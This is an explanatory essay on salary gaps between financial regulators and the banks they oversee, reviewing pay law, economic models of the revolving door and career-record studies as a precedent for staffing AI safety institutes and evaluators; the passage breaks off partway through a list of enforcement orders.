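# Pay gaps between financial regulators and the banks they supervise as precedent for AI

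## How financial regulators and bankers are paid

Governments oversee banks and securities firms through public agencies, whose staff often earn less than the people whose work they check. Economists, auditors and official inquiries have studied this pay gap for decades, often after a crisis. The gap is the difference between what an agency pays someone and what the industry it oversees would pay the same person. A large gap might weaken oversight by keeping able people out, driving them away once they have learned the job, or making them more lenient with a firm that could hire them one day. It might also have little effect if the work attracts people who care about things other than money.

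Financial oversight includes writing rules (regulation), inspecting firms and ordering corrections, much of it in private (supervision), and penalising breaches (enforcement), though people often use these terms interchangeably. Supervision depends most on the judgement of individual employees, especially examiners, who inspect a bank's books, risks and management. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners* lists their duties, which include reviewing balance sheets and loan documents, reading the minutes of directors' meetings, and reporting on whether the institution is sound.

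In the United States several bodies share this work:

- The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined its system.
- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits, supervises most other state-chartered banks and winds up banks that fail.
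- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes rules for the securities markets, inspects brokers and funds, and sues those who break the rules.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised savings and loan associations, which mostly lend for homes, until it closed in 2011.

In Britain, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) did nearly all of this work, overseeing banks, insurers and investment firms until 2013, when two successor bodies took over.

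The movement of staff between financial regulators and the industry, in both directions, is usually called the revolving door. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The revolving door may contribute to capture, but either can occur without the other. Pay is linked to both through what economists call the outside option, the best job an employee could get by leaving.

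The same worry now arises over artificial intelligence. AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. AI evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test models or safety practices from outside the companies that build the models. Those companies, known as frontier developers, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and can pay them far more. Testing a model and reporting its flaws resembles supervision more than rule-writing or punishment, so the record on bank examiners is the natural place to look for a precedent.

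### The federal pay scale and the law of 1989

Most white-collar staff of the US government are paid on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. Base pay in 2026 starts at $22,584, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026). Staff also receive a supplement for local labour costs. Base pay and the supplement together may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior officials. That level is $197,200, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026).

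The cap limits pay at the top of the grid. NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) lists grade 15 salaries in Dallas rising from $160,836 at step 1 to $193,005 at step 7. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, so a specialist at step 8 gets no raise for reaching step 9 or 10, regardless of what a bank might offer.

After the savings and loan crisis, Congress let the banking regulators set their own pay through the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA). Under the U.S. Code's *Comparability in compensation schedules*, each agency must tell the others and Congress what it pays, and "shall seek to maintain comparability regarding compensation and benefits". The OCC and the OTS had new pay programmes running by January 1991, according to GAO's *Pay and Benefits* (1991).

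The duty to seek comparable pay and benefits applies among regulators and does not mention banks. Congress wanted to remove obstacles to recruiting and keeping staff and to stop the agencies from bidding against each other for the same people, according to *Financial Regulators* (2007), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Reserve has no such duty, but several of the other agencies must seek comparability with it, and it agreed to share its pay information. The agencies still had different pay ranges and benefits, and officials told GAO that identical packages had never been the goal.

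In US law, too, "pay parity" means parity with other financial regulators. When Congress extended the arrangement to the SEC in 2002, it allowed salaries there to rise to the level of federal bank examiners' pay, and nobody proposed matching Wall Street. Jickling (2002) noted in *Securities Fees and SEC Pay Parity* that the examiners already earned considerably more than the ordinary civil service scale.

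GAO's figures on departures suggest that competition between agencies was the smaller part of the problem, at least by then. From 1990 to 2006, 15,627 employees left one of the financial regulators voluntarily, not counting retirements, and 13,433 of them (86 percent) resigned from the federal government altogether. The number who moved to another financial regulator each year ranged from 16 in 1997 to 97 in 1991. Some officials credited the comparability rules for keeping that number low, and they may be right. The count of resignations doesn't show how many people joined banks, because it combines those who went to industry, to universities, to state agencies or home to raise children. It also leaves out the Federal Reserve Board, whose staff are not in the government's personnel database.

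### A century of wages in finance

The other half of the gap is what bankers earn, and the longest record of that comes from Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*. For each year from 1909 to 2006 the two economists calculated a simple ratio:

relative wage = average wage in finance ÷ average wage in the rest of the nonfarm private sector

Both averages are for full-time-equivalent workers, so changes in hours do not distort them. Finance covers lenders, insurers and securities firms, including hedge funds. A ratio of 1 means finance workers earned the same as everyone else.

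The ratio of finance pay to other private-sector pay followed a U shape over the century. Until 1933, finance workers earned on average over 50 percent more than other private-sector workers. Most of that advantage disappeared between the mid-1930s and 1950, and by 1980 it was almost gone. It then grew again, and by 2006 the average finance worker earned 70 percent more than the average worker elsewhere.

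Part of that 70 percent reflects education, since finance had also begun to hire more educated people. Philippon and Reshef therefore calculated a benchmark relative wage based on finance workers' education and the return to education in each period. The actual relative wage tracked this benchmark closely from 1950 to 1990 but was about 50 percent above it by 2006. The premium was larger for chief executives in finance, who earned 250 percent more than chief executives in other industries.

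The economists tested whether finance paid more because it attracted abler people, in ways that years of schooling do not capture. They followed the same individuals as they moved into or out of finance and still found a premium in the later years. They also compared financiers and engineers with postgraduate degrees, and found that the two groups earned about the same until 1980, after which the financiers earned more. Risk explains more of the premium, because finance pay had become less certain and rose more steeply over a career. For a worker who dislikes risk, adjusting for these changes cuts the unexplained premium from 50 percent to between 24 and 31 percent. This adjustment may be too large, because it assumes that workers cannot save.

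Philippon and Reshef attribute the U-shaped pattern in finance pay mainly to regulation. Skilled workers left finance after the strict laws of the 1930s and returned as Congress and the agencies loosened the rules in the 1980s and 1990s. Computers cannot be the main cause, since finance had much the same pay advantage in the 1920s without them.

In their conclusion, they write that the premium made it "impossible for regulators to attract and retain highly skilled financial workers". As evidence, they cite the ratio of executive pay in finance to the highest salaries of regulators who were not political appointees, which rose from 10 in 1980 to over 60 in 2005, or to 40 without bonuses. They call this a potential explanation for regulatory failures. In an earlier column for VoxEU, Philippon had called it "clear" that regulators lacked the people to keep up with the industry, but in 2012 they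 wrote only that this "seems" so.

The softer wording is right because the study measures pay in finance, not the competence of regulators. Inferring one from the other is reasonable, but it is still an inference. The study also has no data series on the pay of ordinary examiners. For the salary of "top regulators", its second ratio uses the Senior Executive Service scale, the government's general pay scale for senior managers. The OCC does not use that scale and has nine pay bands of its own, from entry level to senior executives. Running a bank is also hardly a realistic alternative for a career civil servant.

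The timing of the savings and loan crisis is also a problem for the pay explanation. The crisis, which led Congress to pass FIRREA, unfolded in the 1980s, when finance workers earned about what their education would predict. Supervision can evidently fail even when the industry pays no large premium, though federal pay may have trailed private pay in general at the time, so low salaries could still have contributed. Deregulation may have raised bankers' pay, as Philippon and Reshef argue, but it also reduced what supervisors could forbid, so weak oversight in the 2000s might be due more to lost powers than to a shortage of talent.

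The premium also shrinks when the industry does. Philippon wrote in the same column that regulators would be able to hire skilled people cheaply in 2009, as they had in the 1930s. If so, agencies can recruit most easily just after a crash and least easily late in a boom, when risks are building.

### From a pay gap to an information gap

*The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation*, by the Duke University legal scholar Schwarcz, tries to explain how lower pay leads to worse oversight. According to Schwarcz, people in finance earn about twice as much as the officials who regulate them, so agencies hire less able people on average. Earlier scholars had worried that regulators get information late, because firms invent products before officials hear of them. Schwarcz adds that regulators may also be worse at processing the information once they have it. They have to understand the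 loans underneath a security, the security itself, and the market in which it trades, all at once. As a result, they write rules that miss the danger or add to it, and they overlook trouble in the firms they supervise. Enforcement suffers as well, though Schwarcz thinks the number of enforcement staff matters as much as their quality.

The argument depends on the two-to-one figure, which is weaker than it sounds. The Regulatory Review's *The Effect of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* reports that entry-level FDIC staff averaged $51,630, against a median of $90,560 for entry-level investment bankers, a ratio of about 1.75. Senior policy analysts started at $145,757, while high-level financial managers earned $160,900, only 10 percent more. Schwarcz reaches two to one at the senior level by adding the average Wall Street bonus for 2010, $139,940, to the managers' salary, and this bonus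 accounts for nearly all of the gap. But the average bonus in New York's securities industry is not the bonus of a typical financial manager, and the regulator's figure is a starting salary.

Studies disagree about whether higher pay draws people away from public service. Some find that educated and experienced workers are more likely to choose it and accept lower wages for it, while others find that pay determines the choice even for people with a strong sense of public duty. Schwarcz suspects that people drawn to finance care about income more than most. That is plausible for the average finance graduate, but an agency needs to recruit only the minority who care less about pay.

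Schwarcz also concedes that rating agencies, bond insurers and the most sophisticated investors missed the warning signs before 2008 or gave them too little weight. Those firms could pay for talent. If their analysts could not process the information, better-paid examiners might have failed too, which weakens his case. He still thinks that higher pay would narrow the information gap, but he doubts that a government could outbid a profitable industry, and he ends by recommending rules that limit the damage when failures occur.

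### An examiner and a compliance officer

Industry-wide averages don't show which jobs compete for the same people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "financial examiners" wherever they work, including those banks employ to check their own compliance with the law. In May 2025, the median examiner earned $151,360 in the federal government, $124,380 in securities firms, and $80,240 in banks and other lenders. Some of the difference must come from seniority and location, since the medians include compliance employees at small-town lenders as well as those in Manhattan, but the industry does not appear to pay examiners twice as much as the government does.

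Two job advertisements from 2026 allow a closer comparison. The OCC's *National Bank Examiner (Problem Bank Specialist), NB-570-VI* (2026), a post in Washington advising on troubled banks, offered $135,550 to $251,879. The post is in the senior examiners' pay band, and the top of its range is 28 percent above the General Schedule cap. JPMorgan Chase's *Compliance Risk Management Lead* (2026), a vice-president post in New York, offered base pay of $128,250 to $195,000. The midpoints are about $193,700 for the examiner and $161,600 for the bank employee.

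The bank's figure covers only base pay, so it helps to ask how large a bonus would make the two jobs equal, adding other differences one at a time. Federal employees earn a pension that typically pays 1 percent of their highest average salary for each year of service, for life. We assume this is worth 10 percent of salary more than the bank's retirement plan. We also assume that the bank job takes 45 hours a week and the OCC job 40. For job security, a rough guide is Philippon and Reshef's estimate that the rise in unemployment risk in finance since the 1970s, relative to other private industries, was worth about 6 percent of pay.

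| Adjustment, cumulative | Bank pay needed to match | Bonus needed |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint salaries only | $193,700 | $32,100 |
| Pension worth 10% of salary | $213,100 | $51,500 |
| 45-hour week against 40 | $239,700 | $78,100 |
| 6% for the risk of losing the job | $254,100 | $92,500 |

The pension and hours figures are assumptions that readers can replace with their own. The security figure may overstate the job security of government work. In a 2026 notice for an executive post, the OCC warned that new appointees serve a trial period and lose the job unless the agency certifies before the period ends that keeping them is in its interest. New hires must also sell their bank securities, which is awkward for bankers whose savings are in their employer's shares.

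Still, the bank would have to add a bonus of 20 percent of base pay to match the salary, and nearly 60 percent to match the whole package. Some compliance officers may get that much, but many probably do not, because banks pay their compliance staff modestly too. *Wild Idea*, an eFinancialCareers column from the financial crisis, observed that compliance staff earned a fraction of what the dealmakers they watched did. But for someone who could trade or design the products instead, the average Wall Street bonus that Schwarcz used, $139,940, would more than cover every adjustment in the table.

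The pay gap depends on rank as much as on occupation. An examiner-in-charge, who directs the supervision of a large bank, could earn $214,522 to $315,400 in New York under the OCC's *Supervisory National Bank Examiner (Examiner-in-Charge), NB-570-VII.2* (2026). The deputy comptroller in the executive notice runs a whole supervision programme, and the OCC caps total pay for that job at $319,800. Promotion from examiner-in-charge to deputy comptroller therefore raises maximum pay by $4,400. Banks have no such cap, so the gap is widest for the most senior examiners and for those whose skills would get them hired outside compliance.

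## Economic models of the choice between regulating and banking

*The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) offers an explanation for the pay gap other than a shortage of government money. In its model, an agency leaves the ablest workers to the banks even when its budget is large, because less able workers provide more oversight per dollar.

### Why the ablest people go to banks

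The two finance economists assume that workers have either high or low skill, defined as their probability of success. In their numerical example, this is 2/3 for high-skill workers and 1/3 for low-skill ones. The probabilities are the same in both jobs, so the economists do not assume that skill matters more in one job than in the other. A banker succeeds when a project makes a profit, and a regulator succeeds by finding out whether a banker misbehaved. Banks compete for staff until each worker's expected pay equals the profit that worker brings in. Agencies have a fixed budget and try to get as many useful reports from it as they can.

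Regulators also get something besides a salary, which Bond and Glode write as Δ. It could be a sense of public service, a liking for power, or training that pays off later. Bankers get opportunities to gain by misbehaving. The expected value of these after penalties, φ(r), falls as the probability r that a regulator catches them rises. The least an agency can offer is therefore:

agency pay = bank pay − (Δ − φ(r))

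In the example, a successful project earns 300, so banks pay high-skill workers 200 and low-skill workers 100. The net benefit of being a regulator, Δ − φ(r), is 50, so an agency can hire the two types for 150 and 50. The high-skill worker costs the agency three times as much but is only twice as productive. With a budget of 9,000, the agency could hire 60 high-skill workers and expect 40 useful reports, or hire 180 low-skill workers and expect 60 useful reports. It hires high-skill workers only if it has run out of low-skill ones and still has money left.

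This happens because the same 50 is half of a low-skill worker's bank pay but only a quarter of a high-skill worker's, so a sense of mission makes all staff cheaper, but weaker staff proportionally more so. The agency should not respond by making the work less appealing, because it would then have to pay everyone more. A larger budget does not close the skill gap, because the agency uses the money to hire more regulators of the kind it already prefers.

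Suppose a boom raises the profit on a successful project by half, to 450. Banks now pay high-skill workers 300 and low-skill workers 150, so the agency must pay them 250 and 100. The pay of low-skill regulators has doubled, although bank pay rose by only half, and the budget of 9,000 now hires 90 of them, who produce 30 useful reports. The full effect is worse because fewer regulators make misbehaviour less risky for bankers, which makes banking more attractive and raises the pay an agency must offer. Because of this feedback, two countries with similar budgets could end up with very different amounts of misbehaviour.

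In a boom, any high-skill regulators leave for banking first, which widens the gap in average skill between bankers and regulators. Once they have all left, low-skill regulators move to banking too, which lowers the average skill of bankers. The gap then narrows while oversight continues to weaken, so the gap alone is a poor guide to how well an agency is doing.

The skill ranking of regulators and bankers reverses if misbehaviour is worth more to workers than public service. Bond and Glode suggest police forces and criminal organisations as an example, in which the police are more skilled. Their result holds under several changes to the model, including more than two levels of skill and regulators who get some satisfaction from each useful report.

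For bank supervision, the most important assumption is that several weaker regulators can replace one strong one. Bond and Glode concede that if no such replacement were possible, the nature of the work would determine the mix of skills. The assumption probably holds fairly well for reviewing routine loan files. But if only a specialist can follow how a bank values its derivatives, 180 generalists may all miss a flaw in the valuation, and the agency has good reason to pay for the specialist. Schwarcz's information gap is a problem of this sort.

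### How the prospect of a bank job changes a regulator's work

In Bond and Glode's model, regulators do not choose how hard to work or how strict to be. Other economists model people who are already regulators and examine how the hope of a bank job affects those choices.

The oldest worry is that regulators are lenient with firms that might later hire them, which economists call the quid pro quo view. Brezis and Weiss (1997), in *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions*, model this with a regulator, a firm and a legislator. Open bribes are too risky, so the firm promises the regulator a later job that pays more than the regulator's work there will be worth, and the excess pay is the bribe. The firm makes this offer only if lax oversight raises its profits by more than the excess pay. The regulator accepts if the extra income outweighs the discomfort of letting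 the public down. The firm keeps its promise because it will want to make the same deal with the next regulator.

In this model, raising regulators' current salaries does not make them stricter, because they collect the same salary whether they are lenient or not. Only the public salary they could earn later competes with the firm's job offer. The legislator can raise that later salary, or impose a cooling-off period during which former regulators may not work in the industry. The wait makes the firm's promise of a job less valuable because the firm might fail or change its managers in the meantime. If the job were certain, the firm could promise more money to make up for the delay, and only a permanent ban would work. But former regulators are often more productive in the industry they know than anywhere else, so a ban wastes some of their skill.

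According to the skill-signalling view, regulators work harder or act tougher to show future employers their ability. *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) quotes an interview in which the former congressman Barney Frank said the idea that people would criticise a firm and then hope it hired them "goes against what we know about human nature". But the theory only requires employers who can recognise skill and want it, and the employer could be a rival of the firm that the regulator criticised.

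*Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che 1995) gives two reasons why the government may gain from the revolving door. Regulators who study the industry to improve their job prospects may also become better at regulating it, and they may regulate more aggressively to signal what they know. The first benefit disappears if banks mainly want something that doesn't help with supervision, such as a list of contacts, because collecting contacts takes time away from inspections. If banks value goodwill more than expertise, the second effect reverses and regulators regulate less aggressively.

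Che also argues that the government may gain by tolerating some collusion. A regulator who hopes to be paid by a firm to stay silent must first find something the firm wants hidden, and so monitors it more closely. Sometimes the two then fail to make a deal, and the government benefits from the extra monitoring. If such deals nearly always succeeded, only the regulator and the firm would benefit.

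*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) studies the difficulty of getting public utilities to invest. A power company cannot take back a plant it has built if the regulator later holds prices down. If managers and regulators serve limited terms that end together, neither side has much reason to honour an understanding, so the company has little incentive to invest. Staggered terms and later industry jobs for regulators can help, provided that each side responds to what happened before. The improvement depends on cooperation being good for the public. A utility regulator who wins a company's trust may get a power station built, but an examiner on equally good terms with a bank may overlook its bad loans.

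Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2011), in *Credit Ratings Accuracy and Analyst Incentives*, model analysts at credit rating agencies, the private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Ratings become more accurate when banks are more profitable, because analysts then have more to gain from winning a bank job. Accuracy can rise or fall when analysts are more likely to leave for a bank. It can fall because the agency gains nothing from analysts who leave, so it has less reason to pay for accurate work when it expects to lose them.

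Bar-Isaac and Shapiro therefore expect a boom in banking to improve oversight, while Bond and Glode expect it to make oversight worse. Both effects could occur at once, since one depends on how hard people work and the other on who stays. The effect on effort might well come first, because people can work harder immediately but take time to change jobs.

Under the regulatory schooling view, people join regulators to learn complex rules and then sell that knowledge. Inside knowledge of such rules could make a regulator more attractive to a bank, according to the Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014).

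Regulators who hope to sell their knowledge have a reason to make rules complicated, whether or not this improves them. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, describe this as a milder form of capture, in which regulators build up "bureaucratic capital", the knowledge and connections that firms will pay for. Brezis, in *Legal Conflicts of Interest of the Revolving Door*, argues that this is lawful but still distorts the economy. The schooling view is therefore no longer reassuring once complexity does more harm than good. The temptation is stronger for people who write rules than for examiners, who mostly apply them.

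Regulators may also avoid conflict for reasons unrelated to bank jobs. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models public-spirited officials who want to avoid criticism and so make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and mistakes from becoming public. If future employers judge regulators by how few public disputes they have had, wanting to look competent could make regulators more timid.

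### A low salary now and a bank job later

An invented example shows how these incentives combine. An agency pays $100,000 a year in both halves of a career. After the first half, a bank might hire the regulator for $200,000 a year. Banks hire 80 percent of able regulators and 30 percent of average ones. Outside the agency, an able person can earn $130,000 a year throughout, and an average person $90,000. Adding one year's salary from each half of the career, in thousands of dollars, gives:

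able recruit: 100 + (0.8 × 200) + (0.2 × 100) = 280, against 260 elsewhere

average recruit: 100 + (0.3 × 200) + (0.7 × 100) = 230, against 180 elsewhere

Both apply to the agency. The able recruit gives up $30,000 a year at first in exchange for a good chance of earning $70,000 a year more later.

If the government bans regulators from moving to banks, both recruits can expect only 200. That is still enough for the average recruit, so the ban drives away only the able one. To win able recruits back, the agency would have to raise its salary to $130,000 in both halves, and pay average recruits the same if it could not tell the two apart. The economist Amit Seru made a similar argument to PBS, warning that locking the revolving door would leave no skilled people to enforce the rules.

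In this example, the able person applies to be a regulator only because banks pay former regulators more than other able staff. If banks paid former regulators the same $130,000, an able recruit could expect only $224,000 and would not apply, with or without a ban. In Bond and Glode's own two-period version, the less able start as regulators, and those who become highly skilled move to banks while the others stay. A ban in that version makes young regulators more expensive to hire because it removes part of the reward for their training, but it does not deter the ablest young people, who would not apply anyway.

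Now suppose that being strict is as bad for a regulator as losing 10, because it means arguing with the bank and sometimes with superiors. If banks reward skill, an able regulator who is strict has an 80 percent chance of a bank job, and a lenient one has a 50 percent chance. If banks reward leniency, these chances are reversed.

| What happens after the agency job | Value if strict | Value if lenient | Better choice |
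|---|---|---|---|
| Banks reward skill | 270 | 250 | Strict, by 20 |
| Banks reward leniency | 240 | 280 | Lenient, by 40 |
| The government bans the move | 190 | 200 | Lenient, by 10 |

A ban reduces the regulator's temptation to be lenient from 40 to 10 if banks reward leniency, but it removes the regulator's financial reason to be strict if they reward skill. The case for a ban therefore depends on what banks reward. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2017) finds that investment banks mostly rewarded rating analysts for accuracy, except when a bank hired analysts who had recently rated its own securities.

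The behavior that banks reward also affects who applies to the agency. If banks reward leniency, an able person who intends to be strict regardless can expect only 240 from the agency and will take the 260 available elsewhere. The agency then loses some of its most principled potential applicants.

Governments can restrict regulators' moves to industry without banning them. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, favour a conditional restriction that leaves skilled regulators some chance of an attractive career in industry. US law bars senior federal employees paid above a salary threshold from contacting their former agency about its business for a year after they leave. A pay rise that crosses the threshold can therefore reduce an employee's outside options, and some employees keep their pay just below it, according to ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving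 Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023).

The agency could instead match the bank by paying $200,000 in the second half of the career. This would attract able applicants but, like a ban, would remove both the temptation to please banks and the incentive to impress them. Being strict would still cost the regulator 10, so the agency would need some other way to make strictness worthwhile.

### Paying regulators to be strict

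Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, made the case for paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose. The economist Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, shows how large the premium must be. Someone offers a bribe b to an enforcer who earns w and could earn v in another job. With probability p the state detects the bribe and the enforcer has to take the other job. Otherwise the enforcer keeps both the salary and the bribe. Honesty pays just as well as corruption when:

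w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

Rearranging gives the premium:

w − v = b(1 − p) ÷ p

If a bribe is worth $20,000 and the chance of detection is one in four, the enforcer must earn $60,000 more than in the other job to be deterred from taking it. If the chance is one in two, the premium falls to $20,000, and if it is one in ten, the premium rises to $180,000. Higher pay can make up for weak detection, but it soon becomes expensive.

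Becker and Stigler suggested selling enforcement jobs for the value of the wage premium, so that enforcers end up with no more than the market wage. The main objection is that the state could then profit by firing honest staff and selling their jobs again.

The formula also fits bribes better than bank jobs. A bank examiner's outside wage v may be a bank salary, in which case the agency would have to pay more than the bank before dismissal became a threat. Detection is also unlikely, because a regulator and a bank can reach an understanding about a future job without leaving any proof. De Chiara and Schwarz argue that this lack of evidence makes ordinary anti-corruption policies ineffective. The threat of dismissal would be stronger if banks refused to hire anyone dismissed for misconduct.

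Olken also describes a study of hospitals in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), who measured corruption by the prices hospitals paid for identical supplies. After the city began a crackdown in 1996, prices fell by about 15 percent while monitoring was most intense. Hospitals that paid purchasing officers more had detectably lower prices only later, when monitoring was milder. That fits the formula, since pay should matter little when detection is nearly certain.

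The threat of dismissal can deter corruption, but an examiner who merely avoids an argument with a bank has broken no rule. The law professors Todd Henderson and Fred Tung want to reward examiners for results instead. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they argue that examiners before 2008 generally found the problems but did not make banks fix them. Examiners can write a good report without upsetting anyone, whereas confronting a bank may bring trouble and doesn't raise their salary. Schwarcz, by contrast, thinks regulators could not process the information.

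Henderson and Tung would pay examiners partly in "phantom" securities, which are promises of cash linked to the market prices of the bank's debt and shares. Each award would pay out after three to five years and be adjusted for price movements across the industry. Most of the award would be linked to the price of the debt, because lenders lose heavily when a bank fails but gain little when a gamble succeeds. Suppose an examiner holds $8,000 of phantom debt and $2,000 of phantom shares, and the bank takes a risk that raises its share price by 10 percent and lowers the price of its debt by 5 percent. The examiner gains $200 on the shares and loses $400 on the debt, so has a reason to object. An examiner with $10,000 of phantom shares alone would gain $1,000. Examiners would still need some phantom shares, because if they held only phantom debt, their safest course would be to stop the bank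 from taking any risk.

A separate bonus would reward examiners for closing a failing bank at the right time. It would be larger if the deposit insurance fund lost less, but examiners could be penalized for closing a bank so early that the fund lost nothing.

The main objection is that a bank's managers and the wider economy affect its securities far more than an examiner does. Henderson and Tung reply that this doesn't matter at a safe bank, where the examiner has little to correct, and that a reckless bank's debt would fall in price and give the examiner a reason to act. They assume that investors notice the recklessness. Schwarcz argues that even sophisticated investors failed to notice it before 2008, so examiners with phantom debt might have lost little until it was too late. The takeover bonus relies less on market prices, but someone has to estimate what a later closure would have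 cost.

Bonuses could also change who applies. In a version of Bond and Glode's model where workers dislike risk, agencies offer safer pay than banks because they employ less skilled people, who prefer a fixed salary. Henderson and Tung accept that their scheme might attract different people and think this could be an improvement, since examiners chosen for public spirit had not protected the public well. In *Incentive pay for bank regulators*, the legal scholar Ribstein (2011) liked the proposal but wondered why governments should not leave the job to the private sector if private-sector pay works so well for regulators.

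### What the models predict

| Model or view | Recruitment | Exits | Strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and Glode | Ablest start in banks | Ablest regulators leave first in booms | Detection falls in booms |
| Quid pro quo | Favours people willing to be lenient | Lenient regulators get the best offers | Low, unless later public pay or a cooling-off period outweighs the offer |
| Skill-signalling | Bank prospects attract able people | Those who show skill get the best offers | Higher when bank jobs pay more |
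| Regulatory schooling | Training makes up for low pay | Staff leave once banks want their knowledge | More complex rules, not always better ones |
| Salant | No prediction | Staggered exits support cooperation | No prediction; firms invest more |
| Becker and Stigler | High pay attracts many applicants | Few leave by choice | High if detection and dismissal are likely |
| Henderson and Tung | Attracts people who accept variable pay | No clear prediction | Higher if investors notice the risks |

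## Career records of bank examiners and the timing of their exits

Bond and Glode's model predicts that the most able regulators leave first in a boom, and the quid pro quo view predicts that lenient ones get the best offers. Testing either requires career histories, which are hard to find because regulators are a small part of the workforce. The Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of employment, yields only about 15 matched records a year for government financial examiners, from roughly two people. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used CVs from a professional networking website instead.

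Ernst (2023) describes research on early US bank supervision that found agencies recruited competent staff at low pay on the promise of a later career in banking. Comptrollers of the Currency often left to manage banks they had supervised.

### What 34,000 online CVs record

The three economists searched for everyone who listed a job at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the OTS or a state banking regulator. After removing duplicates, they followed the careers of 34,064 people from 1988 to 2013.

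For each year, the economists classified each person as working for a regulator, working in the private sector, studying or unemployed. Someone who moved from a private job to a regulator scored 1 that year, someone who moved the other way scored −1, and everyone else scored 0. The average score is the net flow into regulation. If 40 people in a group of 1,000 join a regulator and 30 leave for private jobs, the net flow is 1 percent. When jobs overlapped, they used the years before and after to date the move. They treated a gap of one or two years as unemployment and a longer one as missing information. Someone who left a regulator and spent six months out of work before joining a bank appears in the data to have moved directly.

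For comparison, the researchers collected profiles of people with similar employers who had never been regulators. They listed every firm that anyone in the sample had worked for, keeping duplicates, then drew 34,064 entries at random and downloaded one non-regulator's profile for each. A large bank that had employed many of the regulators therefore also accounted for many of the comparison profiles.

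The sample includes more than bank examiners. About 60 percent of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which also employs economists, payments staff and programmers. None of the four categories covers universities or other government agencies, so an economist who leaves the Fed for a professorship presumably counts as having joined the private sector.

### Exits rise in good times

Net flows of workers into regulation fell in good times, often turning negative, and had a correlation of −0.6 with economic growth. At least until the financial crisis, they fell mainly because more people left. Outside recessions, about 3.5 percent of the sample moved from a regulator to a private job each year in the 1990s, and about 3 percent in the 2000s, while the share moving the other way stayed near 3 percent. In the data up to 2006, exits fell by about 1.35 percentage points around recessions,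 while entries rose by only 0.15 points.

Hiring accounted for more of the regulators' staff gains after 2007. Lucca and colleagues attribute this to demand for supervisors after the financial crisis and under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened bank oversight. Philippon had expected regulators to hire skilled people cheaply in a slump, but during downturns before 2007 they gained mostly by keeping the staff they had. An agency probably needs a larger budget as well as a recession to recruit many more people.

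These percentages understate how often serving regulators leave, because the sample still includes people after they have left. The economist Cochrane (2014) observed that about 10 percent of the sample moved in one direction or the other each year. A rough calculation from the study's averages suggests that people spent about 36 percent of the recorded years working for a regulator, which would mean that about 8 percent of serving staff left for private jobs each year. That is still much lower than the comparison group, where about 20 percent changed jobs each year.

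The study has no pay data, so it cannot show that better salaries caused the exits. Its closest evidence is on bank profits. When the return on assets of a state's banks was 0.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation, the exit rate was about 0.3 points higher. That fits with regulators leaving when their outside options improve. But people in the comparison group also changed jobs less often in recessions, so some of the pattern would probably appear in any occupation.

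The data also did not show the most able regulators leaving first in booms. Recessions affected exits about equally among those with and without postgraduate degrees. Bond and Glode may be wrong on this point, or a degree may be a poor measure of the ability they had in mind.

### Shorter stays and better-educated leavers

Employees with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others regardless of the business cycle, a large difference given the median stay of six years. Senior staff stayed about four years longer than others, partly because people who stay longer have more time to be promoted.

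Lucca and colleagues conclude that regulators struggle to keep their best people. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they recorded the highest degree on each person's CV, whenever the person earned it. An examiner who left after three years to take an MBA and then joined a bank would count as a highly educated regulator who left early. The measure also puts a research economist, a lawyer and an examiner with an MBA in the same group, and it misses anyone who is unusually good at finding bad loans but never went to graduate school.

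Stays also became shorter. In a linear trend fitted to all entrants from 1988 to 2010, the share who stayed at a regulator for three years or more falls by 1.2 percentage points a year, from 88.4 percent of those who joined in 1988 to about 64 percent of those who joined in 2008.

Self-posted CVs probably exaggerate this decline. Younger people are more likely to post a CV, and retirees are less likely to. The economists adjusted for differences between generations but could not recover jobs that people left out. Someone who spent a year at the FDIC in 1988 may not have listed it in 2013, while a recent graduate may list even a summer internship. This would make the early recruits appear to have stayed longer than they did.

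The study's results give some support to this suspicion. When the economists controlled for education and seniority, people whose job titles they could not rank, including interns, dropped out of the sample. The decline in three-year stays then shrank from 1.2 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the decline in five-year stays halved, from 0.8 to 0.4. Job changes also became more common in the comparison group. Regulators probably found it harder to keep people, but the fall from 88 to 64 percent overstates how much harder, and some of it may have nothing to do with regulation.

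### The test using enforcement orders

Lucca and colleagues also used the CVs to test the quid pro quo view against the regulatory schooling view. If the quid pro quo view is right, fewer regulators should leave when and where their agency is strict. Under the schooling view, more people should both join and leave the agency in strict periods, because knowledge of the rules is then worth more to banks.

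As a measure of strictness, the economists counted the severe orders that each federal agency issued in each state and year:

- cease-and-desist orders, which can limit a bank's growth or force it to sell assets
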